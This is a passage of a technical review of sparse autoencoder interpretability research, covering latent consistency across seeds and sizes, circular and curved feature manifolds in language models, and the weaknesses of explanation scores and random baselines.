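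The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so directions in the large dictionary were approximately sums of directions from a small one. This is good evidence that large SAEs combine features. Stitching instead shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which someone who believes in a true list of features would expect anyway.

### Three predictions of the atomic theory

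The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicts that an SAE will recover the most common true features first, and that a larger SAE will recover more of them. In October 2026 they tested three consequences of the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, whereas the other studies used one activation per token. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

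The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a one-to-one match above 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when they were active instead of by direction, and the figures were then 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

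For comparison, 87% of the Gemini directions at this size had a match in an SAE that differed only in its seed. At 32,768 latents, 54% recurred with another seed and 48% recurred in both larger SAEs. Changing the size therefore removed few latents beyond those that a new seed would have removed. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Persistence also depends on k. When Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, the share of persistent directions fell from 73% to 59%.

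This result is compatible with stitching, because a larger SAE could contain all the latents of a smaller one and many new ones too. Peng and colleagues count how many of the smaller SAE's latents also appear in larger SAEs, while stitching identifies which of the larger SAE's latents are new.

The second prediction concerns different training texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five text collections and found that 26–59% of the directions matched between any two. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. If the overlap came only from similarities between the collections, the principal components should have matched too.

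The comparison has weaknesses. Principal components are easy to beat because a small change in the data can freely rotate two components that explain similar amounts of variance. One of the collections also contained all the texts of the other four. On the other hand, changing the seed alone probably lowers the SAE's score at this size, so the highest score it could reach is probably below 100%.

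The third prediction is that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows will return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues measured how well single latents identified word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and groups of organisms. At every level of these hierarchies, average scores were highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The latent for words beginning with "a" had lost most "ab", "ap" and "as" words in the SAE with 2,048 latents, but covered 93–98% of them in the SAE with 131,072.

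This is weaker support for the theory than it seems because, as described earlier, the loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest ones. Large dictionaries can clearly hold parents and children together, but the looser limit on active latents probably explains the parent's return more than dictionary size does.

The same difference may explain why the two groups disagree about combinations. Leask and colleagues' SAEs kept an L0 of about 35 to 44 at every size, which makes a large dictionary more likely to merge features. Peng and colleagues found merged directions mainly in their smaller SAEs. For example, one latent in their SAE with 4,096 latents covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, but each had its own latent in the SAE with 131,072. The median similarity between the directions for different prefixes starting with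 "a" also fell, from 0.14 at 32,768 latents (k = 64) to 0.01 at 131,072 (k = 128).

### Why the figures differ

The reported agreement between seeds ranges from 30% to 94%:

| Study | Network | SAE | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | ReLU | Equal sizes | Nearest match above 0.7 | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 512 | One-to-one match, at least 0.7 | 92% |
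| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 32,768 | One-to-one match, at least 0.7 | 54% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK | 16,384 | Average similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | Nearest match, at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | Match in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 131,000 | Match in encoder and decoder | 30% |

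Much of the variation in agreement follows the number of latents. In the Gemini SAEs, where the network and the matching rule stayed the same, agreement fell from 92% to 54% as the dictionary grew, although k also doubled. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. Larger dictionaries contain more rare latents, which tend not to recur.

Paulo and Belrose's strict rule requires latents to match in their encoder directions too, which may lower their figures further. But this requirement can detect real differences. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, the decoder direction of the "a" latent still consisted mostly of the same "a" direction as before, even though the latent was no longer active on most words with "ab". A comparison of decoder directions alone could therefore count it as unchanged.

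Training length cannot explain the low figures. Longer training raises agreement, but Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, while Song and colleagues used 500 million. The role of the network is less clear. Agreement in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 generally increased towards the later layers, so embeddings, which come from the end of a network, might show higher agreement. In Pythia, however, agreement was lower in the last layer than in the middle ones.

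### Agreement and correctness

Repeated decompositions can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Principal component analysis, for example, normally gives the same components each time it is run on the same data, but those components cannot be the features of a network in superposition.

SAEs can also agree on a wrong answer, because every run minimises the same loss. For example, every run could learn the same child latent that has absorbed its parent, and they would agree perfectly. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty may be a real case. They agreed best in the GPT-2 study, but on SynthSAEBench's artificial data their directions matched the true ones least well of the five designs.

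Runs can also disagree even when each has found the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run used its surplus latents differently. In their simulations, agreement between runs was never much higher than recovery of the true features, and they treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. But the bound depends on the data and could fail where features form hierarchies that lead to absorption.

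When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that nearly always recurred collapsed, so the agreement on the trained model reflects something that model had learned. But a shared starting point can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, so matches between them may partly reflect their common initial weights.

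Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs have less in common. Principal components repeat exactly on the same data but hardly at all on different texts, whereas a substantial share of SAE latents recur even when the texts differ. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs across their two embedding models. Directions in different networks cannot be compared directly, so they looked for latents active on the same texts. Of about 131,000 latents in each SAE, 11,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. The peculiarities of a single network cannot explain these matches, but a distortion that lowers the loss could appear in both SAEs, because they had the same design and nearly the same training texts.

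## Concepts stored as curves or subspaces

Most of the comparisons so far match latents to features one direction at a time. This assumes that each feature has its own direction, and some concepts don't seem to fit. In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The second coordinate is different for every day, but it places Friday between Sunday and Monday. A day's position on the circle depends on both coordinates, and neither is a concept by itself. The axes are also arbitrary, since putting Thursday at (1, 0) instead would give two other coordinates that work equally well.

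### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Any point in a plane takes two numbers to describe, so a plane alone does not show that two dimensions belong to one feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a representation reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that are never present together, as dog breeds might be. If no choice of axes does this, the representation is an irreducible multi-dimensional feature. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

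Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping each SAE's latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. Days, months and years of the 20th century formed circles in GPT-2, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and the researchers could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

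They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for the other day.

### Two ways to cover a circle

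Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions could reconstruct every point if their values could be negative. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so using these directions also requires their opposites, for a total of four latents. The point at 30 degrees is then 0.87 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second. With 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart, one latent points at exactly 30 degrees and can reconstruct the point alone.

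| Latents | Arc on which each is active | Active at a time | Average squared error | Average L1 cost, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 2 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 24 | 15° | 1 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

Four latents can reconstruct the circle perfectly, but adding more, each covering a shorter arc, still lowers the L1 penalty. Researchers call this tiling. The benefit is much larger when the number of active latents is tightly limited. If only one latent could be active at a time, a total of four latents would leave an average squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.006 for 24.

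In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved general versions of both results. If a feature fills d dimensions and only k < d latents can be active for it, the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With k = 1, halving the error roughly doubles this bound for a circle and multiplies it by 32 for a feature that fills six dimensions.

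Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and saw the loss fall slightly as the number of latents grew. They worry that common manifolds (curves or surfaces along which a concept's value varies) could use up latents that would otherwise go to rare features. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

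But when the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs did not tile and the loss soon levelled off. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to stay inactive outside a narrow arc, and no single threshold gives the same arc at every distance. The researchers could not tell which case is closer to real networks.

### A curve for counting characters

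The most detailed example in a large model is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), so that accuracy did not mean the count was stored along a single direction.

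The researchers first noticed ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million, each active over a range of character counts. One covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten closely reconstructed the whole curve. Changing only the activation's position within the six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke the line.

The curve also explains how the model compares the count with the width of the line. If the model stored each as a number along one direction, an attention head could only multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and a wider line would always give a larger product, so the product would not indicate how close the count was to the limit. With curves, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head's response then peaks just before the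 line is full.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs every point, and the set is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.
- **Shattering:** different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents.
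- **Dilution:** the sets of active latents overlap a lot, but no small set covers the whole manifold.

The four latents in the table are close to an example of capture, and the 24 latents that activate one at a time are a clear example of shattering.

They first trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. Allowing fewer shattered the shapes, and allowing more diluted them.

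They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and years. For each concept, they added latents one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so they classify these SAEs as diluting. On the years manifold, some latents tracked the decade, while others were active on years with the same last digit. A researcher who saw only one of these last-digit latents might label it "years ending in 7" and miss the curve.

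Bhalla and colleagues recovered the manifolds by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, this separated the concepts, but grouping latents by the cosine similarity of their directions did not. Similarity can work when latents tile a manifold finely, because neighbours 15 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.97. It fails when a few perpendicular directions capture the manifold. Without labels, the new method found manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern of joint activity.

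### When the shape is misleading

A smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the network uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" is shifted slightly from Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a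 direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

So seven latents, one for each day, may describe this circle better than a continuous variable does. If so, a dictionary that "shatters" the circle divides it where the network does. The circle is still irreducible by Engels and colleagues' statistical definition, which does not require continuity. However, weekdays are naturally separate, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

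A network can also represent a concept as a circle but calculate with something else. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the month question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14.

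This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day or month that the model had read, before it did the addition. The circle of months represents the input and reappears in late layers for the output. In between, the model computes the sum using other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Those are also multi-dimensional features, but nobody would find them by looking for a circle of months.

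### Groups and regions as units

Several methods from 2026 build groups into the dictionary. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version, each unit is a group of up to six directions, and the sparsity rule limits the number of active groups instead of active directions. Within an active group, the values can vary freely and be negative, so one group can represent a whole circle.

They compared 4,096 groups, 20 of them active, with SAEs that had the same numbers of total directions (24,576) and active directions (120). All were trained on GPT-2. For each measure, the table gives the best result among three SAE designs.

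| Measure | Best SAE | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| First-letter cases fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Prediction quality kept when reconstructions replace activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Explanation score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Groups therefore preserve the differences between related values better, but their reconstruction is somewhat worse. The family absorption score, however, favours groups because it counts a whole group as one unit but each SAE latent separately. The test of identifying members let every method use up to six directions, but the researchers chose the SAE latents that best detected the family as a whole, and latents chosen for individual members might have done better. The first-letter test is stronger evidence because it scored single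 coordinates for both methods.

In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the full circle of months, while 77 SAE latents responded to month names. Removing that group's subspace from the activation reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace had no effect.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same idea to image models, treating an activation as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that groups in robot-control models represent variables such as progress through a task better than SAEs do. But groups can also split, and Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) introduced a new rule for selecting groups in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* to reduce this. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labelled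 objects to push each concept into fewer groups, so it is no longer fully unsupervised.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead. Each region has a centre μ and ten directions of its own, and an activation in it is approximately

x ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀

They trained up to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Pushing activations towards a region's centre usually steered the models better than SAE latents did. Any rotation of the ten directions fits the data equally well, so only the subspace they span is meaningful. Broad topics such as emotions also spread over several neighbouring regions, so tiling returns at a larger scale.

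### Curves as sums of directions

These findings are consistent with the broader form of the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates the claim that features have one dimension from the claim that they add up and grow in proportion to their intensity. A circular feature can add and scale in this way without being one-dimensional. Each point on the circle defines a direction with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so a probe or an SAE latent for Tuesday can be accurate. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this broader sense.

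However, a continuous curve has infinitely many such directions, and none of them is special. The uniqueness theorems don't cover so many directions in one plane, so they can't be used to choose among them. A list of latents also doesn't show which ones belong together or in what order. Gurnee and colleagues call the result a "complexity tax". The comparison of count and width is one rotation when described with curves, but a long list of interactions between pairs when described with latents.

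Their work also shows why researchers still need latents. They found the curve through the ten latents, and they could map it only because they knew how to measure the number of characters. For a concept that nobody can measure, researchers may have only the latents to work with.

### Judging a latent that belongs to a group

The latent for 35 to 55 characters would score badly against the label "character count", because it is inactive at most counts, and badly as a detector of any exact count, even though nothing is wrong with it. Another dictionary could use the ranges 30 to 50 and 40 to 60 and reconstruct the curve just as well, so there is no single right range to check the latent against. We can still test whether the ten latents together cover the curve and whether the network uses it.

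T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* searched for the counting curve in open models and found that automatic labels often miss a latent's role in counting.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that separate runs may learn different latents because different tilings can be equally good. The effect is small for an evenly covered circle. If two runs use four latents each and one set is rotated by 45 degrees from the other, every latent still has a match with a similarity of 0.71, just above the usual threshold. In six dimensions, with latents along six perpendicular directions and their opposites, the best match can be as low as 0.41. A comparison of latents would count this as a failure, even though both runs found exactly the same subspace.

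Comparing subspaces avoids that mistake, but someone still has to decide where one group ends and another begins. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the group's six dimensions. The group could represent one feature for calendar time, or four features grouped together because they seldom occur on the same token.

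## Explanation scores and random baselines

Most latents have no labelled dataset, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is too large for people to read through. Researchers therefore have a language model describe each latent, and then they measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active. This measure, the explanation score, is the most common evidence that an SAE's latents are interpretable.

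### How the score works

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of the explanation score. They picked 200 latents at random from each SAE and showed a language model, the explainer, up to 15 of the texts on which each latent was most active. The explainer wrote a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model, the judge, read the description and 100 new texts. The latent was active at varying strengths on 50 of them and inactive on the other 50, which were chosen at random. The score is the share of texts for which the judge correctly predicted whether the latent was active, so guessing gives about 0.5.

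In simulation, an older method, the judge predicts how strongly the latent is active, and its predictions are compared with the real values. This takes a lot of compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two tests that take less. In detection, the judge decides whether a text contains the feature, as in the procedure above. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. For the description "the tight end position in American football", marking "tight end" would be correct, while marking "about" in a sentence on football coaches would not.

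The two tests can give different results. If a latent is active only on the full stops in sports reports, the description "sports reports" would score well on detection but poorly on fuzzing, because it identifies the topic but not which tokens activate the latent.

The scores are fairly repeatable when the procedure stays the same. In Chanin's repeated scoring, one SAE averaged 0.839, and a difference of more than 0.016 between two single scores was reliable. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in explanation scores to choices in the pipeline, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Chanin checked other measures against known features in artificial data, but he could not check explanation scores this way because those features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

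### Easy and hard negatives

Suppose a latent is active only on texts about dogs, but the explainer describes it as "animals", and the judge applies this description perfectly. If the 50 texts on which the latent is inactive are chosen at random and two of them mention other animals, the judge gets only those two wrong. If all 50 are about other animals, the judge gets all 50 wrong.

| Texts in the test | Score for "animals" | Score for "dogs" |
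|---|---|---|
| 50 about dogs, 50 random | 98% | 100% |
| 50 about dogs, 50 about other animals | 50% | 100% |

With random texts, the wrong description scores almost as well as the right one. Hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the feature but leave the latent inactive, reduce the wrong description's score to chance here. Lamsiyah and colleagues count correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they also want hard negatives and a check that the description distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

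Random negatives do reveal descriptions that are too narrow. If a latent is active on all animals, but the explainer calls it "dogs" and only 10 of the 50 active texts mention dogs, the score is 60%. The usual test therefore penalizes overly narrow descriptions much more than overly broad ones.

Evaluators also have to choose the active texts deliberately, because a feature present on 0.01% of tokens has a 99% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. In a random sample with neither, the description "Socrates" gets a perfect score because the judge always answers no. If 50 of the 100 texts were active, half of them about Los Angeles, the same description would score 75%.

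At the other extreme, a latent may be active on so many tokens that there are hardly any inactive texts to test it on.

### When the coffee latent responds to coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 latents per layer and descriptions written by a language model. Some descriptions fit well. A latent described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese, and another activated on expressions of regret and sadness.

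Others were misleading:

| Description | What the latent responded to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The token "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
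| Discussions of climate change | 96.67% of all tokens |

The ordinary test would probably miss the first of these errors. Most texts with "coff" are about coffee, and 50 random texts are unlikely to mention a coffin. A few sentences about funerals would expose the error.

One layer had five latents whose descriptions all concerned coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases to fit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for drinks. After they rescaled the latents' values to make them comparable, only two of the five lists got the strongest response from the latent with the matching description. So the descriptions were little use for telling the latents apart, though "coffee" was roughly right for most of them.

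These are selected examples, so they don't show how often descriptions fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety.

### Human judges

In *C²R* (2026), three annotators checked the automatic procedure by repeating the work of the explainer and judge for 30 latents. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automatic scores was only 0.74. This can happen if most predictions are easy, because the scores then lie close together and a few disagreements can change their order.

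Such agreement shows that a language model can stand in for a human judge, but not that the test is good. A person told that the dog latent meant "animals" would make the same two mistakes and also score 98%.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) replaces written descriptions with intruder detection, in which a judge has to find the one text that does not belong with the others. People were right 65% of the time on average across 56 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.85. Accuracy was lower, though still well above chance, on texts that activated the latents only weakly. These weaker activations matter because explainers are often given only the strongest examples, so their descriptions may not fit the rest of a latent's activity.

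Language models can also accept too many features as valid. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists judged the validity of 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the model had also accepted. The psychologists therefore rejected nearly two thirds of the features the model accepted.

### Dominant latents

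An average explanation score gives every latent the same weight, but some latents contribute far more to the reconstructions than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity:

dominance of latent i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

If three latents are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging over many inputs gives each latent's mean dominance. In the median SAE studied, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of all activity.

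They also replaced the yes-or-no test with a ranking. For each latent, they sorted texts into three groups by how active the latent was. The judge received the description and one text from each group, and had to order the three texts by activity. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. To check the method, they swapped the high-activity and medium-activity texts for 80 artificial features, which leaves a yes-or-no test unchanged. The ranking test scored the correct description above the swapped one in all 80 cases, while yes-or-no tests did so in at most 22.

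Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. For the most dominant quarter of latents, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK SAEs, where accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because they had many active latents. The overall gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often, and when they changed the explainer and the judge.

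The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some redundant latents split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a similarity of 0.74. In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but only seven of these tokens were the same. Each latent could have an accurate description and a high explanation score. The score tests one latent at a time, so it doesn't show that the two add nearly the same thing to the activation.

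Dominant latents are slightly harder to interpret, but dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activity, and a latent with a large share may have little effect on the network's output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, while latents chosen for their effect on particular tasks averaged 62.3 for grammatical agreement and 81.5 for classifying professions. So latents that matter for a task can be easier to interpret than average.

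### SAEs trained on random transformers

A high score means little if an SAE would have got it without finding anything the network learned. One way to test this is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

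- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread as the trained ones;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

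They trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly with fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

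The obvious reply is that a random network is not empty, because it keeps much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, x = Az, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = (WA)z

This is still a sparse sum with the same strengths z but different directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in toy examples that the sparse structure can also survive a random non-linear network. Such a network may also make activations sparser than its inputs, and they could not say whether their results come from sparsity that the network preserves or sparsity that it adds.

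In a language model, the structure that survives includes the identity of each word, because even a random embedding is the same every time the word occurs. In the model before training, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". These latents reflect information that the activations do contain, but an SAE finding them doesn't show that the network learned that information or uses it.

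The control supports this explanation. It kept the trained weights but removed the consistent link between words and vectors, and the scores fell to chance.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models that the average score did not show. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on a single token and 2 bits if it is divided equally among four. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised models, where latents with a wide spread usually had poor scores. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

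The control's latents also had a wide spread, so a wide spread alone doesn't show learning. But a latent with both a wide spread and a good score is better evidence of learning than a good score alone. Some other measures also separate trained from random networks, including agreement between seeds, as described earlier. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also found that SAEs extracted much more of the chess position from a trained model than from a random one.

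### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
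- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

In the reported results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted versions nearly matched ordinary ones on explanation score (0.87 against 0.90) and on the accuracy of probes using a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on editing facts with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

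The three results came from two different restricted versions. The frozen decoder reached 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the other two figures, and its probing accuracy was 0.66. Across designs, layers and two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds for each version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a small difference.

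The restricted SAEs also learn a lot. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, and an explanation score depends only on when a latent is active. Like probing, the score therefore measures almost nothing about the decoder directions. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, so the score distinguished a learned encoder from a random one.

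A latent with a random direction and a high enough threshold is active only on the inputs that point furthest along that direction. These inputs may have something in common, which could explain why some random latents scored well. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that, in probing, some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a given concept by chance, and the test picks out the best.

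### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder seems to be the most damaging baseline, because it did well at editing, which does use the directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculated a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given feature direction lies within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 random starts. They concluded that the SAE could hardly align with real features and must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

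The calculation rules out an exact match, but not a useful one. Let r be the random start and f a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to r is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its similarity to f is 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given feature, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.1. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move far closer to a feature than chance would bring it.

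Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, so we can see how much this freedom matters. With a limit of τ, the highest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature is √(1 − τ²).

| Required similarity to the random start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
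| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score drops most between the last two rows, where the directions go from slightly adjustable to fixed. This suggests that editing needs directions that align with something in the network, but that slight alignment is enough. The probing scores show no such pattern, which is expected because probing doesn't use the directions.

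The reply weakens the claim that random directions do as well as learned ones, but a high editing score still doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature would fail every recovery threshold researchers normally use. One with a similarity of 0.31 would be mostly unrelated to the feature, yet the editing score at that level was only 0.04 lower than the ordinary SAE's.

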